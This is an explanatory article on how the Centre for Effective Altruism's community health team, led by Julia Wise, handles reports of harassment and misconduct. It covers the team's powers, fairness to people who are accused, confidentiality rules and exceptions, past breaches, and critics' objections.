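# Julia Wise on how the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team handles misconduct

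## What is the community health team, and what is Julia Wise's part in it?

Julia Wise heads the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). People in the effective altruism movement can go to the team when someone else in it has harassed, deceived or otherwise harmed them. Wise has handled such reports for about ten years and has publicly explained the work more fully than anyone else, including the parts she thinks the team may get wrong.

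Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its causes include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. It has no formal membership. Thousands of people take part through local groups, conferences, online discussion and jobs at organisations that share its aims.

CEA, one of those organisations, runs the EA Global conferences, supports local and university groups and the locally organised EAGx conferences, and hosts the EA Forum, the discussion site where Wise has published most of her explanations. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), it had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and had also taken over EA Funds, which makes grants.

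During the events that caused most of the argument about the team, CEA was a project of Effective Ventures (EV), the joint name for two charities, EV UK and EV US, rather than a separate legal body. It announced that it would leave in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, shortly before its current chief executive, Zachary Robinson, started in February 2024. The move took longer than planned, and in early 2026 CEA was still part of EV and hoped to leave by the middle of the year. EV's boards therefore oversaw the team while it was handling complaints about people in the same small community.

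### What "community health" covers

The Centre for Effective Altruism defines community health broadly, as the community's ability to achieve its potential for positive impact. Threats to it therefore include leaders who never hear honest feedback and a culture that puts off people who would have contributed a lot, as well as harassment.

CEA's *Community health* page divides the team's work into three parts. Team members advise people who have run into conflict or unfair treatment. They give guidance on risky projects, such as programmes for high school students. They also advise organisations, events and groups on building a decent culture and dealing with trouble in their own spaces.

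CEA's *Contact our team* gives fictionalised examples based on real situations. In one, which involves no wrongdoing, the organiser of an animal welfare group worries that a new member plans to lobby politicians without knowing enough to do it well. The team suggests how to talk about the risks and what the newcomer could do instead. In another, an AI safety fellowship learns of serious misconduct by one fellow towards another and wants advice on what to do next and what to tell the other fellows.

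Interpersonal harm once took up more of the team's time than it does now. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in a strategy update that reactive casework had historically filled most of the team's capacity, and that staff were moving towards projects in areas of EA that nobody else was looking after. In *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) wrote that by August 2022 the team spent most of its time on work other than interpersonal harm. She wrote about interpersonal harm because she thought it was the part of the team's work that people found most confusing. The team called this "risky actor" work, and it covered anything from needlessly harsh behaviour and dishonesty to sexual harassment and assault.

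The team's broad remit has drawn criticism. In 2023 the team renamed itself Community Health and Special Projects, and explained in CEA's *Community Health & Special Projects* that it also worked on policy risks, programmes involving minors and the quality of reasoning in the community. This was a few months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors. One commenter objected that EA had just failed to prevent major catastrophes, and that the team nominally most involved in managing risk was broadening its work when it should have been focusing on the worst dangers. Wise replied that it was very plausible EA needed more capacity for risk management. Another team member said the team had listed nearly all of these areas because it saw them as possible sources of the biggest risks.

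The objection has some merit, since a team with so many purposes is hard to hold accountable for any one of them. CEA has since shortened its public description of the team. An earlier version of CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* described talks, courses and software tools meant to improve how people in EA reason, as well as past work on communications; a later version omits these. The current staff page also leaves "Special Projects" out of the team's name.

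### Who has worked on it

When Wise described the team in August 2022, it had five members: Nicole Ross as manager, Catherine Low, Chana Messinger, Eve McCormick and Wise herself. Ross stepped back that November to concentrate on the board of EV US during the FTX crisis, and Messinger led the team in the interim. Charlotte Darnell joined from CEA's events team in 2023.

In late November 2026 the team again had five people. CEA's *Meet the team* lists Wise as Community Health Lead. Low, Darnell and Jonathan Mannhart are community liaisons, whom anyone in the community can contact about a problem. Mannhart previously built the community health framework for a series of AI safety bootcamps. Marta Strzyga coordinates projects, runs internal systems and analyses the team's work. The team is small for a movement of thousands, and its size explains much of what it declines to do.

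### Wise's role from 2015 to 2026

Wise came to the job from social work, where she had worked in inpatient psychiatric care, mental health services for prisoners and domestic violence services. She had also organised EA events in Boston since 2011. She joined CEA in 2015, the year the team says its work began, and says she started casework in 2016. She also held other posts in the movement, as a board member of the charity evaluator GiveWell from 2015 to 2024 and as president of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, from 2017 to 2020.

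Wise does not act as a social worker at CEA, but her social work training influences how she works. In the contact post she first published in 2018 and later updated with Low, she describes social work as an effort to reduce future harm and connect people with support, without focusing on blame or punishment. She writes that she takes the same approach in EA. This helps explain why so many of her responses to a report are conversations, and why she discusses excluding someone from a conference mainly as a way to protect other people there.

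Most of what Wise has explained about the system is in three posts. The first is that contact post, which the EA Forum's *CEA Community Health and Special Projects Team* page dates to 12 January 2018. In it, she argues mainly for having one central place to report to. If three people each have a bad experience with the same person, each report looks like a one-off unless somebody knows of all three and can see the pattern.

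The second, from 19 August 2022, is the long account of interpersonal harm. It explains the trade-offs Wise sees and how she handles evidence, and summarises all 19 such cases from roughly the year 2021. It is still the most detailed description of the work, but Wise has added a note at the top saying that not all of it reflects current practice. Any point is worth checking against CEA's website before quoting it as present policy.

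On 6 September 2024, Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) replaced the first with the third, *Contact people for the EA community*. They gave new examples of what the team would and would not take on, and urged readers who knew the older rules to read a new confidentiality policy before sharing anything sensitive.

Wise's job changed between the second post and the third. In August 2022 she named herself and Low as the two people mainly handling interpersonal cases. Around the start of 2023 Low took over most of these cases, and the team's 2023 update names Low as the main caseworker, with Darnell about to join her. It also mentions an outside investigation, then under way, into how the team had responded to reports of sexual misconduct by Owen Cotton-Barratt.

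By then, Wise was leading a reform project and assembling a task force of three to five people to look at how EA organisations choose their boards, manage conflicts of interest and protect whistleblowers. Four of her posts are dated 9 November 2023. They cover conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, ways of escalating a concern, further possible reforms, and what staff had learned at organisations whose leadership "went off the rails". Her later writing has focused on prevention. It includes a guide to checking out a job or internship before accepting it (February 2024), a history of diversity efforts in EA (March 2025) and resources to help group organisers support a good culture (April 2026).

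CEA's staff page gives Wise's title as Community Health Lead, and she calls herself the head of the team in a November 2026 copy of her EA Forum profile. It is less certain when she took over. Low still referred to Ross as team lead in a comment of 12 September 2024. A copy of Wise's profile that lists her posts up to April 2026 still describes her as a community liaison, so she may have taken over in 2026, although people do not always update their profiles promptly.

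The Centre for Effective Altruism still lists Wise as someone community members can contact now that she is head of the team. It says she has particular experience with serious interpersonal harm, mental health issues, organisational policies and being the contact person at conferences and retreats. Because she now manages the team, people with a complaint about its work take it to her, or to Robinson if the complaint is about her.

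### What the team can do

Most of what the team does requires no authority at all. Its members listen, help people think through their options, and advise organisers and managers who have to make a decision of their own. Beyond that, Wise listed five possible responses to a report of harm in 2022:

- taking no action
- talking to the accused about how to improve their behaviour
- restricting them from CEA events
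- informing other EA groups, projects or organisations about the problem
- very rarely, warning the public

Only the third of these is strictly a power, and the team has it because CEA owns the events. Elsewhere the team depends on persuasion. Wise tells group organisers that the team can exchange information with them and give an opinion, but that CEA does not dictate their choices and they may well do something different. In 2023, when the team considered putting more of its effort into AI safety, a staff member conceded that it would have fewer means of influence there, since it could not keep people out of events that CEA did not run.

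The team has little formal say over other employers, as a recent exchange on the EA Forum shows. Someone announcing a hiring decision there mentioned having sent the community health team a draft. Wise replied publicly that she had received it about 16 hours beforehand. She could only give her opinion, which was that nobody should hire a person with a fraud conviction for a finance or philanthropy role.

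The team also has influence outside conferences. Three of the 19 cases from 2021 involved advice or information for a grantmaker or funder, and Wise writes that she sometimes recommends against people for roles such as community organising. Because a few funders and employers matter a great deal in this field, a private word from the team could harm someone more than missing a conference would.

### What it does not do

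Wise says the team is not a court. A court would discuss the evidence openly and let the accused argue their case before reaching a judgment. She writes that she would ideally like to do the same, but she often lacks permission to reveal what she has heard. If a crime has taken place, she thinks the victim should consider going to the police, though she acknowledges that some victims reasonably decide not to.

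The team also does not offer restorative justice, a process in which the person who caused harm and the person harmed work towards repair. Wise says the staff lack the training and capacity for it. They do not provide mental health care, but they can point people to it and sometimes advise when a community member is in crisis. They are not CEA's human resources department, though they have given some smaller EA organisations HR support. CEA may help pay for a professional mediator, HR adviser or lawyer when a group or project needs one.

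The limit on the team's role in conference admissions is the least clear. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) states that the team is not responsible for admissions to events such as EA Global, though it often gives input. But in her 2022 post Wise describes telling people herself that they could not come, and two years later she and colleagues wrote about working with the events team to restrict people over serious past behaviour. The events team may formally make the decision, but that probably makes little difference to someone CEA turns away because of a report.

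The threshold for acting has also risen. CEA links to Wise's 19 cases on its current contact page, but cautions that they date from a time when the team took on more minor issues, so staff would not necessarily take all the same steps today. The change also shows in the team's examples. In 2024 the team illustrated its work with a man who felt that someone at a conference had criticised his career choice too harshly; a team member emailed the critic, who replied with an apology. The current page does not include that story, and its nearest equivalent is about a group member with multiple reports of misconduct against him.

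CEA still asks people to have a low bar for sending information because, as Wise explained in 2018, a small incident may turn out to be part of a pattern. So reporting something minor can help the team even if the person who reports it sees nothing happen as a result.

### Why Wise tells people not to rely on it

A community health team can give people false confidence. Newcomers who hear that CEA bans people for bad behaviour may assume that everyone who remains has been vetted. Wise lists this among the trade-offs she finds difficult. She wants people to know that the team acts on bad behaviour, but she does not want to suggest that EA spaces are "fully screened and safe", because they are not. She asks readers to keep using their own judgment and to pay attention to their instincts if something seems wrong.

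Her description of the work supports the warning. The team knows only what people choose to report. Some do not want the accused to find out that they spoke, so she can receive an alarming report and be able to do very little about it. Restrictions are mostly private, so other members of a local group may never learn that CEA has barred someone from its conferences. Many of the places where people in EA meet, such as shared houses, workplaces and parties, are outside CEA's control.

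Wise's impression is that EA doesn't differ much from other communities in how often these problems arise. She bases this on the number of reports she receives relative to the thousands of people involved. Some people have told her that EA is better than other communities they know, and others have said it is worse. Many people never report harm, so reports are a poor measure of how much takes place, and she offers the comparison only as her best guess.

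## How does the team act on a report, and is it fair to the accused?

The team's response to a report depends mostly on whether the person who made it will let the team talk to the accused. Wise (2022), in *Our team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community*, CEA's copy of her EA Forum post, describes how she works with and without that permission. Most of the argument about fairness concerns the cases where she doesn't have it.

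### When the accused can hear the complaint

When someone tells Wise about a bad experience with another person, she discusses how they might handle the problem and asks if she can speak to the accused. With permission, she contacts the accused, repeats the account, and asks if there is anything they want to add or think she should know.

Wise says the two people typically agree on the basics of what happened but emphasise different parts and often interpret it differently. Sometimes they then talk to each other, alone or with her present, or she passes messages between them. Some of these exchanges clear up misunderstandings and end in apologies, often from both people. In other cases they still see the situation very differently, and Wise may remain unsure what happened.

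In *Mediation for bullying, sexual harassment and other community problems*, Wise (2021) told EA organisations that opinions are mixed on using mediation where one person has much more power than the other. She thinks face-to-face mediation is inappropriate in some cases. Passing on a message or an apology at least spares the person reporting from sitting in a room with the accused.

The team can do any of this only if the person reporting agrees. A respondent to Ngo's (2022) EA Forum post, *Brainstorming ways to make EA safer and more inclusive*, asked why the team wasn't visibly taking men aside to warn them that they were making people uncomfortable. Wise replied that the team had definitely done this when the person reporting was willing, but that others had asked it not to.

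### When the accused cannot: the example of "Steve"

Wise illustrates the harder cases with "Steve", a composite of several real people. His ex-partner says he acted in a way she found intimidating during an argument. Later, someone from an area where he used to live says several EA groups there knew him as pushy. One of the local people adds that Steve pushed to keep staying in their home after they wanted him to leave. All of them want to remain anonymous to Steve.

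These reports are not equally strong evidence. The ex-partner and the host describe things that happened to them, while the account of his reputation is second-hand and may partly repeat what the host had told others. Wise acknowledges that even several reports may not give an accurate picture.

Steve then applies to attend EA Global. Wise tells him he can't come to CEA events because she has heard multiple concerns about him. He asks what they are, and she apologizes and says she doesn't have permission to tell him. Wise thinks his request is understandable. She also expects his friends to wonder whether the process was fair if he tells them he was turned away and has no idea why. But the people who came to her don't trust him, fear retaliation and don't want an ugly public argument.

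CEA often gives rejected conference applicants no explanation, whatever the reason for the refusal. According to CEA's *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, staff receive thousands of applications and don't think giving detailed feedback on all of them is a good use of their time. Applicants can send more information if they think CEA has missed something. Steve could do that, but he would have to guess what the concern about him was.

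In cases like this, Wise's usual compromise is to keep the person out of EA Global and EAGx conferences and to recommend against them for some roles, such as community organising. She usually doesn't object to them doing research or writing jobs. Sometimes she tells the local group organiser what type of concern she has heard, so the organiser could know more about the complaint than Steve does.

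Wise keeps these restrictions as private as she can, which limits the damage to Steve's reputation if he has done nothing wrong. It also means that few people can notice a mistake. She acknowledges that the restrictions "will be unfair if the concerns are false or overblown." For example, if Steve misses a conference, it is harder for him to meet people who might hire or fund him.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) current public example is milder. In it, "Frank", a fictionalised group member, has several reports against him. CEA stopped admitting him to its programmes "for a time" and advised his group's organiser on setting limits. Staff still say they may ask permission before contacting others who were directly involved.

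### How the decision depends on the odds

When Wise doesn't have permission to speak to the accused, she weighs the harm to them if the accusation is inaccurate against the harm to other people if it is accurate. She doesn't give numbers, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the choice.

Suppose barring an innocent person does 10 units of harm and admitting a dangerous one does 30. If *p* is the probability that the concern is true, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) from barring the person and 30 × *p* from admitting them. Barring does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 25%.

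A team that accepted these numbers would therefore sometimes bar people who were probably innocent. At a probability of 40%, the expected harm is 6 from barring someone and 12 from admitting them, so the team would bar them, even though six in ten people barred at that probability would have done nothing wrong. The threshold depends heavily on the size of each harm. If the concern is minor and admitting the person would do only 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 67%. If exclusion could wreck a career and does 90 units of harm, against 30 for admitting a dangerous person, the threshold is 75%.

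Now take 100 people, half of them innocent and half dangerous, with the original harms of 10 for barring an innocent person and 30 for admitting a dangerous one. Barring them all does 500 units of harm, and admitting them all does 1,500. Suppose the team hears from each person first, and 35 innocent people and 5 dangerous ones convince it to let them in. It then wrongly bars 15 people and wrongly admits 5, for a total harm of 300. If 15 dangerous people had convinced the team, the total would have been 600, and barring everyone would have done less harm.

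Hearing the accused helps if the team is reasonably good at telling honest accounts from dishonest ones. Wise says her understanding sometimes changes a lot after she hears from the accused. This suggests that she is missing important information when she can't speak to them, though her later view may not always be right.

### The seven trade-offs

Wise lists seven pairs of competing aims. She thinks both aims in each pair are valuable and isn't sure the team has the balance right.

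| Aim | Competing aim |
|---|---|
| Act on signs that someone is causing problems | Avoid unfairly damaging a person's reputation or place in EA |
| Take on only what the team can realistically handle | Avoid standing by while people do harm |
| Let people share useful research even if they have behaved badly | Stop them gaining status in EA that helps them do more harm |
| Avoid holding up hiring and projects when talent is scarce | Avoid a culture that excuses bad behaviour from productive people |
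| Act firmly on behaviour that makes women uncomfortable, and improve the gender balance | Leave room for dating and spontaneity, and don't make men fear ruin over a slip or a distorted accusation |
| Show people that the team acts on bad behaviour | Avoid implying that EA spaces are fully safe |
| Give people a second or third chance if they improve | Avoid turning EA into a place for rehabilitation |

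In February 2023 Wise added a note saying she hadn't been clear enough about second chances. She had meant situations such as someone making inappropriate comments and getting feedback about it, "not something like assault."

### Twelve months of cases

Wise published her summaries of the 2021 cases partly so that people worried about bans could see how often they happen. She thinks the year was fairly typical. She gives the total as 19, but the list has 20 entries. The last is a request for help in documenting the bad behaviour of people outside EA, so she may not have counted it. Grouped by main outcome, the 20 entries are:

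| Main outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Ban from one or more CEA conferences | 2 |
| Removal from an online group | 1 |
| Mediated conversation or relayed apology | 3 |
| Direct conversation between Wise and the person causing concern | 2 |
| Advice or information for someone else | 8 |
| No action | 4 |

Neither conference ban is clearly like Steve's case. One person had reportedly put another community member in physical danger on purpose and sent them threatening messages. Wise discussed it with both people, and their written correspondence appeared to confirm the account. The other ban is closer to Steve's case. Wise had multiple reports about someone, and several people would not attend events if that person was there. She barred the person from at least the next conference, but doesn't say whether they got to hear the details.

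In seven of the 20 entries, Wise describes hearing from the person the concern was about. Some of these conversations worked in that person's favour. After one public accusation of abuse, she spoke to both people and concluded that the behaviour didn't appear abusive and that the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong.

In another case, a grantmaker had heard a vague report of misconduct. Wise traced it to its source, found that the problem was less serious than it had sounded, and got permission to tell the grantmaker what it was. She then joined a call in which the two people explained their perspectives to each other. *My life would be much harder without the community health*, a post defending the team, argues that whisper networks would exist without the team and that the team doesn't make them worse. In the grantmaker's case the team improved one, but unlike a whisper network,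 it can also bar people from EA Global.

Other entries show that the team can do little without permission from the person reporting. In one, a group member reported unwanted touching but did not want the other person to know, so Wise could suggest only limited steps to the organiser.

The most serious entry involves a sexual assault from years earlier. The survivor was already in a restorative justice programme with the person responsible, and did not want Wise to remove them from EA or identify them publicly. Wise met the person, discussed how their views and behaviour had changed, and said that if they violated anyone's boundaries again, she would warn others.

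One commenter in Ngo's thread argued that victims should have this kind of control, because people won't report if reporting brings consequences they don't want. Another replied that a perpetrator who escapes serious consequences may continue the misconduct, and that a victim still coming to terms with what happened may not be ready to judge that risk. Wise's warning reduces the risk of further misconduct only if she hears about the next incident.

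### The due process objection

TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer, makes the most forceful case for the accused. In a comment under Wise's post, they said it was extremely unwise to take serious action against people who can't hear and understand the allegations against them. Eleven days earlier, *Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023) had criticised a community investigation into Nonlinear, an EA organisation.

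TracingWoodgrains argued that a community that lets hidden accusations lead to real penalties will eventually reproduce nearly all the harms that courts developed due process to prevent. On this view, fear of retaliation isn't enough to justify hidden accusations, because false accusers and people who have misread an ambiguous situation fear it too. If the team acts on such accusations at all, it should do so with "immense restraint and caution."

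Wise did not reply in the thread. Her post had already conceded that she would prefer an open process and that the current one will sometimes be wrong. She defends it by arguing that doing nothing can also hurt people, and that revealing who spoke would make them and others less willing to report problems. That is a reason to respect a request for secrecy, but it doesn't make the accusation more likely to be true. She also doesn't answer the prediction that the errors will build up over time.

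Wise's contrast between her team and a court is a little too strong, because courts sometimes act before hearing both sides. In a separate EA Forum discussion of restraining orders, on *jsevillamol's shortform*, a commenter quoted the rules in their own city, where a judge can issue a temporary order at once without telling the other party, with a hearing about two weeks later.

That is a useful comparison for Steve's case, because he gets no later hearing. Wise may go back to the people who reported him if she learns more, but he can answer the allegations only if they change their minds. The 2021 ban from "at least the next CEA conference" and Frank's temporary exclusion are easier to defend. A time limit with a review at the end would make a mistake less harmful, even when the team can't reveal its evidence.

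### Is the team too cautious?

Other critics think the team is too slow to act. S.E. Montgomery commented under Wise's post that CEA seemed overly cautious by default. Montgomery asked whether there had been cases where the accuser and the accused both did valuable work, CEA responded cautiously, and the accuser drifted away from EA feeling that nobody had taken the complaint seriously enough.

Wise answered the next day that she was sure it had, and that this made her sad. She also knew people who thought CEA had been too aggressive in excluding people on limited evidence. She wanted to take both kinds of disappointment into account, but couldn't base decisions on them alone, because almost any decision would leave someone feeling the team had gone too far one way or the other.

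This doesn't quite answer the question about CEA's default. We would expect complaints from both sides if the team had the balance right, but also if it were too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. Wise doesn't say which mistake she thinks is more common.

Outsiders can't tell whether the team handled one conflict in a local group well, because the details are private. jsevillamol accused the team of handling it badly, and thought it set too high a bar for simple precautions such as inviting the people involved to separate conferences. Catherine Low replied that staff had spoken to several of those affected and found an interpersonal conflict, with no sexual harassment, threats of violence or other seriously harmful behaviour that would justify the steps jsevillamol wanted. Both agreed that the team had been trying to make a good decision.

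Some people who report problems are happy with the response. In *My experience with the Community Health team*, someone whose partner had emailed Wise about an incident recalls feeling protected, taken seriously, and glad that the report could help track a pattern. The writer kept going to EA Global and now works on CEA's EA Global team. People who left after a bad experience are probably less likely to write about it on the EA Forum.

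### Does it matter how useful the accused is?

Two of Wise's trade-offs, on research and on scarce talent, imply that a person's work could affect how EA treats their misconduct. SeeYouAnon, an anonymous commenter in Ngo's thread, objected that a person's usefulness should play no part in the response to predatory behaviour.

bruce, another EA Forum commenter, agreed and asked how the team would even measure someone's impact: by their forum posts, or by whether they worked for an EA organisation? People who seem impactful also tend to have seniority and power, which sexual abusers can exploit. And it is easy to see what EA would lose if a productive person left, but harder to count the people who would stay away because they thought it was unsafe. bruce warned that if a scandal followed and the team had ignored clear warnings because of someone's impact, that would be "pretty damning."

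The disagreement was partly about which cases people had in mind. The commenter Habryka said that some people are only a bit rude or bad-tempered, and that of course EA should care about keeping their contributions. Wise said that in a typical report, someone had made the reporter or their friend "kind of uncomfortable", and the reporter wanted the team to notice if others reported more.

Wise also narrowed her point about research to questions like whether someone who had treated people badly should still be able to post research on the EA Forum or receive a research grant, which she found hard. She did not mean it to apply to conference attendance. SeeYouAnon replied that posting on the Forum also gives people status, which can help them do more harm. Wise did not respond to that, and her earlier reply did not address the talent trade-off, where a person's usefulness matters most directly.

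Low gave a fuller answer in April 2023, after *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) had announced a project on those groups' experiences in EA. A commenter called lilly asked whether the team would respond differently to the same facts if the person's work was more valuable.

Low said that if the team had good reason to think someone had committed a serious offence, such as assault, it would not want them at CEA events, however valuable their work. It had made about five exceptions among thousands of conference applications over seven years. In some cases, the victim did not want the team to act, for instance because that might put them in more danger. In others, the assault was long ago and the team had strong reason to believe the person was no longer a risk.

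When the behaviour is minor or the team has only hearsay, the person's usefulness can affect how the team responds. If admissions staff or a grantmaker already think the person is a borderline candidate, the team might recommend against them. If the staff or grantmaker see a lot of value in the person and want to go ahead, the team tries to reduce the risk instead, for example by talking to the person about their behaviour or suggesting that a colleague do part of the work.

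This answers bruce's objection when the team has good evidence of a serious offence. In other cases, two people with the same record can still be treated differently because one seems more valuable. That is reasonable enough for rudeness, but hearsay can also concern something serious, and it may be all the team has if people are afraid to speak openly about someone powerful. lilly had also asked what policies or procedures would stop a person's value from influencing the response, but Low did not name any.

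## What does the team keep confidential, and when has that failed?

If someone asks Wise not to reveal what they told her, she keeps quiet even when the report alarms her and she wants to act on it. Wise noted in 2022 that some institutions, such as universities, let staff break a confidence in these cases for the good of the community, but she rejected that rule for herself. CEA has since written a confidentiality policy with several exceptions that her 2022 post did not mention.

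### Why Wise won't break a confidence

Breaking a confidence might let Wise deal with a problem now, but the person who trusted her, and others they talk to, would be much less willing to tell her about problems later. She expects that to be worse for the community in the long run. She also writes that she never wants someone to regret talking to her.

She accepts that this sometimes leaves her able to do very little. One of the 2021 cases involved a physical struggle, and the person who reported it did not want her to publish anything more about it. The team suggested ways to make the people who might be affected safer. In another, someone had a bad experience in a meeting with a member of their local group but wanted no action against that member. Wise and an organiser planned how to avoid the type of situation that led to it. Steps like these may help within one group, but they don't warn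 people who meet the accused elsewhere.

Wise tells the person she is ready to do more if they later let her speak more openly. Some people may agree if the behaviour happens again.

Her argument depends on how many people a broken promise of confidentiality would deter from reporting problems, and she gives no figures for that. Suppose revealing one report would stop one person from harassing others but lead three people to keep similar problems to themselves. The community loses more than it gains if those three would have let the team act, but it loses much less if they would all have insisted on secrecy, because the team could have done little with their reports.

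The argument is weakest when someone is in serious danger, since acting on one report may then matter more than receiving several later ones. CEA makes an exception for such cases.

### What people can ask for

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) took effect on 11 August 2024. Before that, the two main caseworkers had slightly different rules. Wise and colleagues said in their old contact post that both would act if someone was in physical danger, but only Low would act on a risk of serious mental harm.

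Under the 2024 policy, a caseworker typically discusses with the person what should happen to their information. Common requests include:

- sharing no identifying details with anyone, even the rest of the team
- keeping the information within the team
- making sure the accused doesn't find out that the person spoke to the team
- giving the accused only an agreed summary of the type of concern
- doing nothing unless someone else complains
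- taking certain steps, and telling only the people who need to know

The first makes it harder for the team to spot patterns, and spotting them was Wise's main reason for having a central place to report to.

The team may ask the person if it can do more when it thinks that would prevent further problems. If they say no, CEA promises to follow their wishes, subject to the exceptions below.

### When the team may share information anyway

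When several people report the same situation and only some of them want confidentiality, the team may share what the others told it. The accused could still guess who else had spoken.

The team may also use information against someone's wishes if it thinks a person is in serious danger. For example, if someone said they were planning to hurt another person, staff might warn the target or notify the authorities. CEA counted one such case between 2015 and August 2024.

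The legal exceptions are wider. Because CEA is part of EV, caseworkers might have to tell others at CEA or EV about:

- someone in physical danger
- misconduct that happens in person at an EV conference or office
- misconduct against someone who works or volunteers for EV, or did so at the time
- a potential crime or other serious misconduct by someone associated with EV or effective altruism

The last item, read literally, could cover most of the serious reports the team receives, since nearly everyone it hears about has some association with EA. CEA says that when caseworkers outline a case to EV's lawyers, the lawyers very rarely ask for identifying details.

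EV may discipline an accused person who works or volunteers for it, even if the person reporting didn't want that. EV would try not to reveal who raised the problem, but can't always avoid it. It might also have to tell the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, about a serious concern involving a trustee. Courts and government agencies can demand information too, and CEA warns that its list of legal exceptions may be incomplete.

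CEA knew of only one time since 2015 that EV had shared private information from the team for legal reasons, and everyone whose information it shared had consented. This count doesn't appear to include the outlines that caseworkers give to EV's own lawyers.

Wise's social work licence adds one exception to confidentiality. It requires her to report abuse or neglect of a person who is under 18, over 60 or has an intellectual disability, but only if whoever describes it has first told her they are speaking to her because she is a social worker.

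### Checking whether someone works for EV

CEA lets people check whether the EV exceptions might apply before they describe a problem. In its example, someone wants to report "Jane Smith" without involving HR or lawyers. They can email an assistant who isn't a caseworker and ask whether Jane works for EV, giving no other details. They can use a throwaway address and include other names to disguise the one they care about. The assistant answers and doesn't pass the names on.

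The person can separately ask a caseworker whether they would tell HR or the lawyers if someone at EV did a particular thing. If the caseworker says yes, the person may decide not to give any details.

This protects the person reporting, but it also means EV may never learn about misconduct by its own staff. A "no" from the assistant doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because the check covers only employees, contractors and trustees, while the exceptions also cover volunteers and people formerly associated with EV.

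### Is the policy up to date?

CEA promised to record any changes on the policy page, and a copy from 30 June 2026 shows none. But some of the policy's details are out of date. It names Wise, Low and Darnell as caseworkers, but not Mannhart, who is now also a community liaison. The assistant who checks names isn't among the five people on CEA's current staff page for the team. By the end of 2025, CEA also had its own legal and HR staff, so EV's lawyers may no longer be the main people caseworkers consult.

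calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025), in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, announced that EV was winding down, and CEA's delayed departure from it would make more of the policy obsolete. Effective Ventures' *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in March and still online in July, describes CEA as a project that EV sponsors and lists community health work among the reasons for using personal information. It is unclear whether CEA has left since then. Anyone with a sensitive report should ask who outside the team might now see it.

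### The two mistakes Wise has acknowledged

In November 2021, Wise publicly listed two occasions when she failed to keep something confidential. She estimated that over six years she had handled about 135 situations where confidentiality was requested or implied. That is a known failure rate of about 1.5%, but the true rate could be higher, because people don't always find out when someone passes on what they said. In the 2024 policy, the Centre for Effective Altruism says the team has made "a few mistakes" and refers readers to Wise's two, so there may have been others.

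In one case, someone told Wise in confidence about a problem they had heard of. The two agreed that she would look into it and talk to one of the people involved. She then also talked to others in a way she thought would probably be fine, but she didn't check with the person who had told her, and they were not fine with it. Wise thinks she may have made it harder for the victim to gather evidence about what had happened.

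The other mistake involved Alexey Guzey, who was writing a critique of *Doing Good Better*, a book by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of CEA. Guzey asked if he could send Wise a draft in confidence, and she said yes. He sent further versions the next week. When she saw 18 pages of technical material, she decided she wasn't a good person to review it and forwarded it to someone on MacAskill's team. In her shorter account, she says she sent it to the colleague whose book it was about.

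Wise said she had forgotten the request for confidentiality in Guzey's first email and hadn't looked back at it. She had thought of the draft as a document to review. She was much more confident that she would have remembered the draft was sensitive if it had been about something more personal.

Guzey published his critique in 2018, and MacAskill replied to a point that was not in it. MacAskill added a note saying that the post kept changing, so he might seem to be answering something since removed. Guzey objected that he had removed the point before publishing. It had appeared only in a draft he had sent confidentially to a CEA employee and several friends.

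### How serious was the Guzey leak?

Guzey later accused Wise of knowingly concealing the leak. An anonymous critic on the EA Forum thought the original oversight mattered less than Wise and MacAskill's failure to tell Guzey about it. The critic also complained that CEA added the error to its public list of mistakes only after Guzey discussed it publicly, three years after it happened. In her apology to Guzey, Wise said she had now added it to the list, which is consistent with that timing.

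Another commenter defended Wise. They called the leak a serious breach of her duty, but found her explanation plausible and had seen no evidence that she had deliberately hidden the leak. They argued that Guzey had suffered no harm beyond the broken promise. MacAskill had been able to prepare a response, but the commenter said people in EA often share criticism with its target beforehand for that purpose. They accepted that MacAskill had known the draft was confidential and hadn't told Guzey he had seen it, and said MacAskill had since apologised.

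Wise's forgetfulness could explain why she forwarded the draft and why she didn't immediately tell Guzey. It doesn't explain why he had to wait three years for an answer after publicly asking why MacAskill was responding to the draft, since MacAskill, at least, could have told him then.

The harm was also limited because of what Wise leaked. If she had forwarded a harassment report to the accused, she could have exposed someone to retaliation.

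CEA attributes some of the team's mistakes to not discussing explicitly how much confidentiality a person wanted. The 2024 policy addresses that and might have prevented the mistake with the investigation, but it would not have helped Guzey, who had explicitly asked for confidentiality. People can't rely on CEA's public list, *Mistakes we’ve made* (2024), to learn about newer breaches, because CEA last updated it in January 2024 and no longer actively maintains it.

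### Can what people tell the team reach funders?

In a May 2021 email, Wise wrote that people asked for her impressions of those they were considering funding, and that if someone brought complaints to CEA, "it's hard for that to stay separate from what funders hear." Linda Linsefors quoted the email in a December 2022 comment under Wise's post on interpersonal harm.

Wise replied that she would keep specific facts secret if asked to, such as someone's struggle with addiction or poor performance in a job. But if a funder wanted her opinion of that person's work, she would probably say in general terms how excited she was about their fit for it. She wasn't sure she had ever based such an opinion on what the person had told her, rather than on her own observations or other people's accounts. She later edited the reply to say that she didn't remember ever doing this and should develop a clearer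 policy.

Linsefors was not reassured, and thought that either Wise didn't understand how important funding decisions were to people in the community, or she did and had kept quiet about her influence on them, which would be deceptive. Linsefors argued that it isn't safe to confide in someone who is also an evaluator, because reporting a conflict almost always makes everyone involved look at least a little bad.

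This is a good objection even if Wise never did what she described, because people decide whether to report based on what they think might happen. A lukewarm opinion can lose someone a grant as easily as a damaging fact can, and they may never learn that she gave it. But if the team told funders nothing, it couldn't warn them about an applicant several people had accused of harassment. It could still give such warnings without letting what applicants say when seeking help influence its opinions.

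Under CEA's 2024 policy, people can ask the community health team not to share their information any further, but CEA doesn't say whether this covers a general impression that a caseworker forms while talking to them.

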